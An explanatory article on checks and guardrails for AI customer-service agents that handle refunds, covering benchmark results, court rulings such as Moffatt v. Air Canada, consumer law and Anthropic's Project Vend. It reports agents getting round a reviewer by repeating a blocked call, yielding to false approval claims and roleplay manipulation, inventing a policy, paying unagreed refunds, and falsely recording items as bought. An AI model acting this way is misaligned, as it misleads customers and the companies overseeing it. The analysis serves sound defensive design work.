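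On the airline tasks, the rate of success in all three attempts rose for four of six agents and fell for two. On the telecom tasks, it rose for all eight agents, by an average of 17 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 39.5% to 80.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 74.6% to 82.5%. Telecom agents often give up on a fault too early, and JevAct has a separate check that looks for untried troubleshooting steps before the agent hands over to a staff member or tells the customer nothing more can be done.

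A policy check also can't catch every wrong action. An agent can book the wrong day, for example, without breaking any rule. The researchers labelled 260 state-changing calls from development runs and found that 101 were incorrect. Of these, 42 failed none of the compiled questions, because the questions covered the policy and these calls went wrong by not matching the customer's request.

### Checks that follow a workflow

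A check that runs only when the agent makes a state-changing call may come too late. In telecom, the agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer to change a setting on their phone, and confirm that it worked. The agent can get all of this wrong without proposing a change to the company's records.

*PolicyGuide* therefore has a model turn the policy into a workflow, a graph of steps with branches for different requests. Each time the customer writes, a model reviewer finds the first step that the conversation hasn't completed and tells the agent to do that next. Code stores the position in the workflow, so neither model has to keep track of it.

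With GPT 5.4 as both agent and reviewer, telecom pass^4 rose from 0.19 to 0.61. Airline pass^4 was 0.62, compared with 0.58 for *PolicyGuard*'s reviewer and 0.46 with no guard. Retail scores were nearly the same for all three, at 0.61, 0.61 and 0.60.

The airline total doesn't show that the agent did better on permitted actions with PolicyGuide than with PolicyGuard, but worse on refusals. With PolicyGuide, it completed nine of the 26 permitted actions in all four attempts and refused correctly in 22 of 24 tasks, compared with five and 24 with PolicyGuard. PolicyGuide removes only the first unauthorised state-changing call after each customer message, so an agent can get the call through by immediately repeating it.

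The workflow helped much more when something outside the agent kept track of it. On a 40-task telecom test set, pass^4 was 0.25 for the unguarded agent, 0.33 with the workflow in its prompt but no reviewer, and 0.68 with the full system. On the airline tasks, putting the workflow in the prompt added only one success out of 50. On a 40-task retail set, it lowered pass^4 from 0.58 to 0.35, so a long procedure in the prompt can apparently make the agent perform worse.

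The researchers also checked whether the agent followed steps in the right order on telecom tasks, which τ²-bench doesn't score. They counted an attempt only if it reached the right result and followed every applicable step, such as diagnosing the fault before trying to fix it. PolicyGuide did this in 56% of 160 attempts, compared with 18% for an unguarded agent and 13% for PolicyGuard.

Running a reviewer after every customer message is expensive. PolicyGuide costs about 40 cents per conversation, while PolicyGuard's reviewer added about one cent to an airline conversation with GPT 5.4. Paying 40 cents could be worthwhile to fix a fault that would otherwise need a technician's visit, but hardly to change a delivery address.

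### False claims of approval

Some customers falsely claim that a manager has approved their request or that they have already completed the checks. *PolicyGuard* tested GPT 5.4 on the 24 refusal tasks with such claims, and with false approval notes inside the results of tool calls. Without a guard, the agent refused correctly in all four attempts on 16 to 18 of the tasks, depending on the type of claim. With the reviewer, it did so on 21 to 23, down from all 24 when there were no false claims.

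*PolicyGuide* tested agents against customers who argued persuasively from false facts. These customers got a forbidden change in 20% of attempts when the agent was unguarded, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. The reviewers resist such claims mainly because they have instructions to accept facts only from tool results.

Even 8.7% would be far too high for a refund tool that anyone can reach, because a fraudster can keep trying. The attacks were also written in advance and did not adapt to the reviewer. Where a company records approvals in a database, code can check the record and ignore the customer's claim.

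### What simulated customers can and cannot show

With simulated customers, researchers can repeat the same request with and without a check and compare the results with a known right answer, without losing anyone's money. This makes simulations useful for finding out why a check fails. Researchers could never have withheld the conversation from a reviewer while serving real passengers. When they did so in simulation, the result of zero was hard to explain except by the missing messages.

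They are a worse guide to how much a check would help a particular company. Nearly half of the airline tasks call for a refusal, while most real customers probably ask for things they are allowed to have. GPT 5.4's single-attempt results in *PolicyGuide* give an estimate of the effect of this difference, assuming its success rate on each type of task stays the same and only the mix changes.

| Protection | Success on refusals | Success on permitted actions | Overall, 48% refusals (as tested) | Overall, 5% refusals (invented mix) |
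|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% | 64% | 45% |
| ToolGuard's code | 96.9% | 21.2% | 58% | 25% |
| PolicyGuard's reviewer | 100% | 44.2% | 71% | 47% |

When few requests are forbidden, ToolGuard's wrongful blocks cut success almost in half, and the reviewer's advantage over no guard shrinks from seven points to two. Neither figure reflects how serious a mistake is, because τ²-bench counts a wrongly refused upgrade and a wrongly paid refund as one failed task each, though a company may care much more about one of them.

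Results also depend on how the simulated customer behaves. *Think Before You Act* found its large telecom gains with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. When gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead, the rate of success in all three attempts changed by −1.8 percentage points, with an interval from −7.9 to +4.4. If changing the model that plays the customer can remove the whole effect, the effect may not carry over to human customers.

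Real customers also write in many languages, change their minds, and leave when an agent asks them to confirm the same thing three times. The tests measure how many turns a check adds but not how many people would give up. A company can first run a new check on live conversations without letting it block anything, and have staff read the cases it would have refused. It can then turn the check on for a small share of customers and count how many abandon the chat.

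## Refund promises made in conversation

A check on tool calls runs only when the agent calls a tool. In the kettle case, the agent could write "Don't worry, we'll give you your $39 back" and never call issue_refund. No check would run, no record would change, and the customer would wait for money that nobody had sent. The agent could also write "I'm afraid we don't refund breakages", and a customer who was owed a refund might close the chat and buy another kettle. The company may be held responsible for either message, even though neither involved a tool call.

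### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling on a refund promise made in conversation. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family.

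The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could use a refund form to apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the airline's site. According to that page, the airline did not accept bereavement requests once travel was complete.

Moffatt bought a flight out for $794.98 and, five days later, a flight back for $845.38. An employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that they discussed claiming it retroactively. Moffatt applied on 17 November and later sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline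 still refused the refund.

The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts.

| What Moffatt had to show | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's reply conflicted with the airline's own page |
| Air Canada was negligent | It took no reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
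| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | Customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for full fare |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for its whole website, including the chatbot. He also rejected the argument about the link, saying that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. Finally, the airline relied on its contract terms, but it never gave the tribunal a copy.

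To calculate damages, Rivers added taxes and charges to two fares of $380 and subtracted the result from what Moffatt had paid. He awarded $650.88, and with interest and tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. The amounts listed in the decision actually give damages of $670.88, because two of the totals are each off by $10 in the airline's favour.

### How far the ruling reaches

The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to the Canadian law firm Lerners, and its decisions don't bind other courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a lawyers' mailing list, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem "rather superficially". The result was also partly due to a weak defence. An airline that produced its contract, or had shown a clear warning beside the chat, might have done better.

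A more senior court in Germany has since taken a similar view. Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) recounts that a cosmetic clinic's chatbot described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither doctor held. A consumer association sued the clinic. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm attributed the chatbot's replies to the clinic as its own conduct, according to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, and ordered the clinic to stop the false claims. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The case concerns advertising, so it doesn't settle whether a customer can hold a company to a refund that its chatbot offered.

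A Chinese court reached the opposite result on different facts. When a user asked about university admissions, a general-purpose chatbot gave wrong information about a campus. The user objected, but the chatbot insisted that it was right, offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which the user did. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) explains that the court held that the offer did not express the provider's intentions and that the user could not reasonably rely on it. The provider had displayed prominent warnings that the content might be inaccurate, and the user had shown no actual loss.

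That ruling probably gives an airline or a shop little protection. The Hangzhou provider's app answered questions on any subject, and the court thought it unrealistic to check every answer. A shop's agent answers questions about terms that the shop wrote and can check. A customer also has much better reason to believe what an airline's chatbot says about the airline's fares than a general chatbot's promise to pay if its answer is wrong.

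In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has published guidance before any such case. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance is not a court ruling, but the CMA is likely to follow it.

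PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) goes further and concludes that courts, regulators and insurers "now agree" that a company is responsible for what its chatbot says, but the only ruling it cites is Moffatt. Decisions are still few and come from different areas of law, but a company that deploys an agent should expect to be held responsible for what the agent tells customers about the company's terms.

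### Cursor's invented policy

Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, which misdescribed a real policy, a support bot at Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, invented one in April 2025. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that customers had started getting logged out when they switched devices. One wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam" saying this was expected. The email, which eWeek quotes, described "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

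Sam was an AI system, and Cursor had no such rule. The company's co-founder Michael Truell said so on Reddit, apologised, and said Cursor was investigating a bug that logged people out. By then the story had spread among programmers, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions, though nobody seems to have counted how many.

The two errors call for different checks. Air Canada's web page contradicted its chatbot, so comparing the two would have revealed the mistake. Cursor probably had no page stating that customers could use several devices, because companies seldom write down restrictions they don't have. A check that blocks only replies that contradict company documents would probably have let Sam's email through. To stop it, the check would also have to block any claim about policy that the documents don't support.

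A rule that the company's documents must support everything the agent says is very strict. It would block "I'm sorry about your grandmother" and might block "Try logging out and back in." Someone therefore has to decide which sentences count as claims about policy, and that requires judgment about language.

### Four protections and the Air Canada reply

With **fixed approved wording**, a model detects that a customer is asking about bereavement fares. Code then sends a paragraph that a staff member has approved, rather than one the agent has written, such as "Please ask for a bereavement fare before you travel. We can't apply it afterwards." If the approved paragraph had matched the policy page, Moffatt would have got the right answer.

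But Air Canada's chatbot may have given the wrong answer in fixed wording. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI, and that many company chatbots in 2022 picked from prepared replies. If Air Canada's did, a person had written the wrong sentence, and the chatbot would have given it to everyone who asked. Fixed wording stops a model from improvising, but it doesn't ensure that the chatbot's reply matches the web page. The airline needed to generate both from the same source, or at least compare them whenever one changed.

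Fixed wording also doesn't answer many of the questions customers ask, such as "I fly in three hours and don't have a death certificate yet. Can I still get the fare?"

A **lookup** gives the model the facts and lets it write the sentence. For bereavement fares, an invented tool might return:

```
request before travel: accepted
request after travel:  not accepted
```

A model that has just read the lookup result is much less likely to invite claims from people who have already travelled, but it could still skip the lookup or misstate the result. To prevent skipped lookups, the program can run the lookup itself whenever the topic comes up. To catch misstatements, code can extract every number in the draft and block any that the lookup didn't return. This check would have caught "90 days", which isn't in the result above, but it would have missed the equally wrong "You can apply after you've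 travelled" because that sentence contains no number.

In a stricter version, the model writes a placeholder and code fills it in. The model writes "You need to request this fare {deadline}", and code replaces the placeholder with "before you travel". This works well for prices and dates. Inside Retail reports that Olive, the shopping assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, gave unclear or wrong answers about basic prices. Code could have copied the price from the product database. However, the model still writes the surrounding words, so a correct deadline can end up in a misleading sentence.

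A **model reviewer** can compare the whole draft with the policy before the customer sees it. The program splits the draft into claims and finds the closest policy passage for each one. The reviewer then classifies the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not covering it. The Air Canada reply plainly contradicts the policy, and most current models would probably detect that. The check depends on finding the right passage. If the search had returned an old help article that repeated the 90-day offer, the reviewer would have approved the reply.

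The tests of PolicyGuard are only indirect evidence for this kind of review, because its reviewer judged tool calls rather than replies. False alarms matter more for replies than for tool calls, because there are many more replies. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 replies a day and 100 of them misstate a policy. A reviewer that catches 90% of the bad replies and wrongly flags 3% of the good ones will flag 90 bad replies and 297 good ones, so more than three-quarters of its flags will be mistakes. If a flag only sends the draft back for rewriting, each mistake delays the reply by a few seconds. If it sends the customer to a staff member, 297 people a day wait unnecessarily. The company can reduce false alarms by reviewing only replies that mention money, deadlines or rights, but it may miss some that refer to these indirectly.

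### Why a ban on promises is hard to write

Banning the agent from making commitments, as many companies would like to do, would not have prevented the Air Canada reply, which gave instructions for applying for a fare but no promise of a refund. Moffatt didn't need a promise to win, because negligent misrepresentation covers inaccurate information.

A ban is better suited to cases like the Hangzhou chatbot's offer of 100,000 yuan, which anyone would recognise as a commitment. With most replies about refunds, it is harder to tell whether they are commitments. The table shows three invented replies about the cracked kettle, tested against two simple word filters.

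| Reply | What it does | Filter for "refund" | Filter for "I'll" or "we'll" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We refund items that arrive damaged." | Describes the policy | Blocks | Allows |
| "Yours arrived damaged, so you should get your money back." | Applies the policy to this customer | Allows | Allows |
| "I'll make sure you get your $39 back." | Promises the money | Allows | Blocks |

A filter that blocks any message containing "refund" will block harmless descriptions of refunds and miss promises that don't use the word. Filtering for "I'll" catches some of these promises but also blocks "I'll send you a returns label". Neither filter catches "you should get your money back", which a customer could take as a promise, although "should" might mean either that the refund is likely or that the customer is entitled to it.

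A model reviewer can read all three replies in context, but the company still has to define what counts as a commitment. If the ban covers "you should get your money back", the agent can only recite the policy to people who want to know how it applies to them. Allowing the phrase can lead a customer to expect a refund that a later check on the tool call blocks, and the customer may have a screenshot of the agent's reply.

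The ban also has to lift once issue_refund succeeds, because "You'll have your $39 within five days" is then accurate and useful. The program can write that message itself, using the amount in the payment record, and a reviewer can block any draft in which the model announces a refund. The reviewer still has to recognise that a draft announces a refund, but code can check whether one was issued by looking for a successful issue_refund call in the session. This prevents the most expensive false promises while still letting the agent explain the policy.

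### Telling customers they have no remedy

Guardrails against refund promises don't help a customer whom the agent wrongly turns away, and they may make the agent more likely to refuse. Suppose the kettle arrives intact but stops heating after 45 days, and the agent replies, "Our 30-day returns period has ended, so there's nothing we can do." The shop's policy does set a 30-day limit, so a reviewer that compares the reply with the policy would approve it. A check on tool calls wouldn't catch the mistake either, because the agent called no tool.

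In Australia the reply could well be wrong. Consumer law there guarantees that goods will work properly, and a customer whose goods fail may be entitled to a repair, replacement or refund, depending on the fault. According to the Australian Treasury (2025), nothing a business says or does can take these rights away, and shops are not allowed to display "no refunds" signs.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces this law. Its *Recent developments in artificial intelligence* (2025) identifies a risk that chatbots won't consistently give accurate information about these guarantees. The ACCC expects businesses to make sure that chatbot replies don't conflict with their legal obligations. A government review that the ACCC cites found no evidence that the existing rules on company liability are unsuitable for AI. Inside Retail adds that overpromising a refund can also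 be misleading conduct in Australia, so an agent risks breaking the law whether it overstates or understates a customer's refund rights.

The reference text can itself be wrong about the law. When the ACCC reviewed more than 2,000 Australian retail websites, it found many return policies and terms that could mislead customers about their rights. A reviewer that checks replies against such a policy will approve unlawful refusals. Worse, it will block a correct reply telling a customer that the law may entitle her to a repair after 30 days, because the reply contradicts the policy. The company has to correct the policy first, or give the reviewer a summary of the law and tell it that the law takes priority.

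A reply can also mislead without containing a false sentence. In October 2025, the ACCC took Microsoft to court, alleging that it had told subscribers they could either accept a more expensive plan with AI features or cancel, without mentioning a third plan that kept the old features and price. The case concerns Microsoft's messages to subscribers rather than a chatbot, but an agent can similarly offer store credit without mentioning that a refund is available. A reviewer that only checks whether each sentence is supported will miss the omission, so it also needs a list of the options the agent must mention in each situation.

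Fixed wording works better here than for bereavement fares, because the basic statement of rights is the same for every buyer in the country. When a chat about a return ends without a refund, code could add "If your item is faulty, you may have rights beyond our returns policy" and a link to a staff member. Some customers who had just changed their minds would see the message unnecessarily, but that would do the shop little harm.

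Inside Retail suggests forcing a handover to a person whenever a conversation involves refunds or consumer guarantees. That would catch more errors but give up much of the saving from having an agent. A narrower rule could require a handover only when the customer reports a fault and the agent is about to refuse. The agent would need judgment to recognise that "it's been making a funny smell" describes a fault, much as a bank's agent needs it to recognise that a customer is disputing a payment.

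Wrongful refusals are also harder to discover than false promises. Moffatt had a screenshot and spent months pursuing the airline, but a customer who believes she has no rights has no reason to complain. The CMA advises businesses to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers about refunds. Reading only complaints would miss most of these cases, so the reviewer should read a random sample of chats that ended in a refusal. If one refusal in 50 is wrong, a sample of 200 has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of including at least one wrongful refusal.

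## Faulty goods, returns and goodwill payments in retail

Some refunds are legal rights and others are gestures to keep a customer happy, so a shop has to know what it owed the customer before it can tell whether a refusal was wrong. Much more of the decision can be automated in some cases than in others.

### The EU's 14-day right to withdraw

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, anyone who buys goods online from a business normally has 14 days after delivery to withdraw without giving a reason. This right looks ideal for a hard-coded check. If a kettle arrives on 3 March, a program can read that date from the courier's record, add 14 days and accept a withdrawal until the end of 17 March. The agent only has to recognise that "I've changed my mind and I'm sending it back" is a withdrawal.

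The exceptions are harder to code. Mondaq's *Mattresses Matter To The CJEU* lists several, which the table sets beside some invented products.

| No right to withdraw from | Easy case | Unclear case |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised goods | A ring with the customer's initials | A sofa in one of 40 standard fabrics |
| Goods that expire rapidly | Fresh fish | A potted plant |
| Newspapers | A daily paper | A magazine with a toy attached |
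| Sealed goods that are unsuitable for return for health or hygiene reasons, once the customer has unsealed them | An opened lipstick | In-ear headphones |

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the hygiene exception in *slewo v Ledowski* (C-681/17). Sascha Ledowski ordered a mattress from the German online retailer slewo on 25 November 2014 and removed the protective film it came in. On 9 December, he emailed slewo to say he wanted to return it (dates from the opinion of the court's legal adviser, CJEU, 2019). That was 14 days after he placed the order, so he was in time whatever day the mattress arrived.

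Slewo's terms repeated the hygiene exception almost word for word. A programmer could have turned them into one line:

**no right to withdraw = hygiene product and sealed and unsealed by the customer**

Ledowski admitted removing the film, so the dispute was about whether a mattress is a hygiene product at all. The court decided in his favour in March 2019. The judges began from the principle that exceptions to the right to withdraw must be read strictly (*Sealed without a reason*, 2019). In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, they compared the mattress with clothes, reasoning that many garments touch the skin when customers try them on, yet nobody requires special protection to prevent this. According to CJEU's *Consumers' right of withdrawal from online purchases applies to mattresses* (2019), the court presumed that a trader can clean or disinfect a mattress and resell it. The judges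 also pointed out that successive hotel guests sleep on the same mattress.

After this ruling, a broken seal ends the right only if the trader can't make the product fit for resale, even by cleaning it. Warehouse records don't show whether that is possible, but a shop doesn't have to judge it for every return. Someone with legal advice can label each type of product once, and code can apply the label to every order, which keeps the cost per case low in Kaplow's terms. But the label may be wrong. A shop that had marked mattresses as hygiene products in 2014 would have refused every unwrapped mattress until someone read the judgment and changed the label.

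Deciding the amount of the refund can also require judgment. Under the directive, a customer who handles the goods more than needed to check what they are like must pay for the resulting loss in value. Checking a mattress surely involves lying on it for ten minutes, but probably not sleeping on it for ten nights. A staff member has to inspect the mattress and decide how much value it has lost.

### A faulty washing machine in Australia

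The EU right starts from a number of days. Australian law on faulty goods starts from a standard. If goods have a "major failure", the customer can choose a refund or a replacement. If the failure is smaller, the shop can choose to repair the goods instead. Under the Australian Consumer Law, a failure is major in any of these situations:

- A reasonable consumer who knew about the problem wouldn't have bought the goods.
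- The goods differ significantly from their description or from a sample.
- The goods are substantially unfit for their usual purpose, or for a purpose the customer mentioned before buying, and nobody can easily fix them within a reasonable time.
- The goods are unsafe.

Suppose a customer writes, "My washing machine keeps stopping halfway through. I want my money back." The machine cost $1,100 and arrived 14 months ago. The shop sends a technician, who finds a faulty control board.

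| Question | Answer in this case | Recorded or judged |
|---|---|---|
| When did the customer receive it, and what did it cost? | 14 months ago, $1,100 | Recorded |
| Has the shop repaired it before? | Once, three months ago | Recorded |
| How often does it stop? | "About one wash in four" | The customer's account |
| Did the customer cause the fault? | The technician thinks not | Judged, then recorded |
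| Should a machine at this price last longer than 14 months? | Yes | Judged |
| How long will the repair take? | Five weeks, because the part is out of stock | Recorded, as the supplier's estimate |
| Is five weeks a reasonable time? | Probably not, for a household with no other machine | Judged |
| Would a reasonable consumer have bought it knowing all this? | Probably not | Judged |

The failure is probably major, so the customer can have her money back. If this were the first fault and the technician had the part in his van, the failure would probably be minor and the shop could insist on repairing the machine. If the repair took twelve days, sensible staff might disagree about whether the failure was major.

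Code can still help by collecting the order, the repair history and the supplier's estimate before a staff member sees the case. Code shouldn't refuse the claim because the manufacturer's 12-month warranty has ended, since rights under the Australian Consumer Law are separate from that warranty and can last longer. A shop could also store the decision in a field called major_failure for code to read when paying the refund, but the decision would still be a person's judgment.

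A shop is free to give more than the law requires, so hard-coded approvals are much safer here than hard-coded refusals. A rule could refund any appliance under $150 that a customer reports as faulty within 60 days. Some customers would get money they weren't owed, but nobody would lose a legal right. Claims outside the rule would go to a staff member instead of being refused.

### Caps on goodwill payments

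A goodwill payment is money, credit or a discount that a shop gives without legally owing it, such as $10 for a late parcel. The shop can therefore set any limit on these payments and have code enforce it.

The most obvious limit is a cap on each payment. In *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds*, a developer building an agent for Shopify stores proposes blocking any refund above $200 or the value of the order. The developer would also pause the agent after a run of errors and log every action, but lists no cap per customer or per day. If the code checks each refund against the order on its own, it will allow five $40 refunds on a $40 order. It has to compare the order's value with the total refunded so far.

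Goodwill payments need a running total too. Suppose a shop caps payments at $50 each, $100 per customer in any 90 days, and $2,000 a day across all customers. The table shows what the shop could lose in two cases. In the first, one customer asks for $45 on 20 different days in the same 90-day period. In the second, a fraudster with 500 accounts asks for $45 twice from each account in one day.

| Caps in force | One customer, 20 requests | 500 accounts, two requests each |
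|---|---|---|
| $50 per payment | $900 | $45,000 |
| $50 per payment, $100 per customer | $90 | $45,000 |
| $50 per payment, $100 per customer, $2,000 per day | $90 | $1,980 |

In this example, the cap on each payment blocks nothing because every request is below it. The cap per customer stops the persistent customer after two payments, but not the fraudster, who stays within the limit on every account. Counting goodwill payments by payment card or delivery address would help, though students in the same building may share an address.

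The daily cap limits the loss, but the fraudster can still use up all but $20 of the day's budget with 44 payments. The remaining $20 is enough to pay only two honest customers $10 each for a late parcel. When the shop reaches the cap, the program should pass further requests to a staff member and warn someone that the budget has gone unusually fast.

Code also has to update the totals at the right moment. If a customer has used $60 of her $100 limit and opens two chats at once, both may read the total as $60 and approve another $40, giving her $140 in total. To prevent this, the program can reserve the $40 before it sends the payment and release it if the payment fails.

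A cap also doesn't make the agent choose a sensible amount. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested six models with a customer who wanted a $1,200 refund, a case the agent was supposed to escalate without paying anything. With an unlimited refund tool and only general instructions, agents paid a refund in 54 of 60 attempts. With support instructions and a cap of $500 per call, no refund exceeded $500, but in nine attempts the agent paid a partial $500 refund that the customer hadn't agreed to.

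Most of that improvement probably came from the instructions, because only one call above $500 reached the check. The cap also applied to each call separately, so it would have allowed $1,200 in refunds through calls of $500, $500 and $200. The researchers work for Skilder, whose product they were testing, and they simulated both the refund tool and the cap.

### Offering remedies in order

Many companies want the agent to offer something cheaper before it pays a refund. Stettler and colleagues tested this with a business customer whose software service had failed. The company's policy set out these steps:

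1. Check what the customer's plan covers and open a support ticket.
2. Offer a 30-day extension, once.
3. If the customer declines, offer a 50% service credit, once.
4. If the customer declines that as well, refund at most $500.

Every agent could read the policy through a tool, and the researchers provided the other tools in three ways. Some agents had all the tools in a single list. Others worked under a coordinator that handed tasks to specialist agents. The rest used Skilder's system, in which an agent has to load a role, such as "Tier 1 Support", before it can use that role's tools. For two of these arrangements, the researchers also tested a version with a hard-coded check that blocked the refund until the log showed the ticket, the extension offer and the credit offer. Each of the six models made five attempts in every version.

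| Version | Refund paid too early, of 30 | Whole task correct, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Single list, instructions only | 9 | 20 |
| Coordinator and specialists, instructions only | 18 | 9 |
| Skilder roles, instructions only | 5 | 25 |
| Single list with check | 0 | 27 |
| Skilder roles with check | 0 | 24 |

The early refunds don't seem to come from agents failing to find the policy. In a related test that ended before the refund stage, every agent retrieved the policy, but a third of those with a single list still failed to record the credit offer. A model can evidently read an instruction and still not follow it when a customer is asking for money.

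As expected, the check removed early refunds completely. Its effect on the rest of the task was less consistent. With a single list, it blocked a refund in eight attempts, and in six of those the agent went back, made the missing offer and later paid a valid refund. With Skilder's roles, it blocked a refund in twelve attempts and the agent recovered in only eight, so the number of correct attempts fell slightly. With a single list, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no correct attempts without the check to five out of five with it, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 already had five out of five without it. The check clearly mattered more for some models than for others, but five attempts per model are too few to rank them.

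The log can also omit an offer that the customer received. In another of these tests, agents sometimes described the extension in a message without calling the tool that records the offer. A check that relies only on the log would then block the refund, even if the customer had already turned the extension down. The agent would have to offer it again, which the policy forbids.

This order of remedies is fine for goodwill, but it could be unlawful for the washing machine. A customer with a major failure can choose a refund immediately, and code that made her decline an extension and a credit first would apply the wrong policy every time. The shop should decide whether a claim concerns a legal right before running a check like this.

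### Anthropic's shop and its discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes the first phase of an experiment in which a model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging program. Unlike simulated customers, Anthropic's employees chatted with the agent for weeks and exchanged information with each other.

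Employees talked the agent into many discount codes. It also let people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes at a loss. An employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to give customers what they asked for.

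The December instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Anthropic added several things:

- The inventory system now always showed what the shop had paid for an item.
- The agent could create payment links, so customers could pay before it ordered anything.
- Instructions told the agent to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product.
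- A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set targets.

Anthropic names the research procedure as one of the most effective changes. Prices went up, delivery estimates became longer and more realistic, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The procedure was an instruction, so its application still depended on the model's judgment.

The chief executive, Seymour Cash, was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop was still giving money away. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. A shop that caps only discounts could have the same problem, so its running total should include refunds and credits.

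Anthropic attributes some of this to both agents running on the same model and sharing its weaknesses. That can't be the whole explanation, because PolicyGuard's reviewer also used the same model as the agent it checked, and it helped. That reviewer had a written policy and a checklist to compare each action with, while Seymour Cash had sales targets and rules it had announced itself, such as a minimum margin of 50%. The inventory system already listed the cost of each item, so a program could have enforced a minimum price exactly.

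Discounts eventually became rarer after Anthropic wrote stricter instructions. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline was due to the instructions.

Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break both versions. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד* carries a reporter's account. At first, a person had to approve each order. Later, the agent could spend up to $80 on a single purchase from a starting budget of $1,000. Nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced that everything was free. Another cited a company rule he had made up. Within days, the agent had given away almost all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and the shop had lost more than $1,000.

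The $80 limit applied to the agent's purchases but not to its prices, which it could set to zero. Limiting one kind of state-changing call does little if the agent can lose the same money through another.

More recent reports are more favourable, though they come mostly from Andon Labs, which runs these shops with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Lukas Petersson, said in June 2026 that he didn't think humans could do much better than the agent now running the office machine. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, also describes a test in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to manipulate another of the company's agents. The agent rejected a forged letter of official approval on hotel notepaper, which is an encouraging sign that it can resist forged authority. But it also recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything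 the night before the journalists needed it. The article gives no figures for discounts or refunds.

### Suspected abuse and generated photographs

Some customers lie about damage, and image generators have made it easy to fake a photograph of a cracked kettle. Faking damage is most profitable where the shop refunds without asking for the item back. A customer who uses the EU's right to withdraw has to return the goods, so they gain nothing from a fake photograph.

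Code can catch careless false claims by comparing a new photograph with those from earlier claims, checking whether its recorded date is before the delivery, and counting how many claims the account has made. None of these checks proves much alone. A phone with the wrong clock can put a false date on a genuine photograph, many messaging apps remove the date, and a newly generated picture won't match any earlier one.

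A model trained to detect generated images can catch more fakes, but it will also flag some genuine photographs. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 photographs of damaged kettles, of which 40 are fake. A detector that catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine photographs will flag 32 fakes and 48 genuine ones, so 60% of the flagged photographs will come from honest customers.

If the shop automatically refuses everyone the detector flags, it saves $1,248 by not paying $39 to each of the 32 liars. It also refuses 48 people it owes a refund. If each of them costs the shop more than $26 in lost future profit and time spent on complaints, the shop loses money overall. That doesn't count the harm to the customers, for whom $39 may be a week's bus fares, or the insult of being treated as a thief. A flagged customer may also have trouble with her next claim, unless the flag expires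 or someone checks it.

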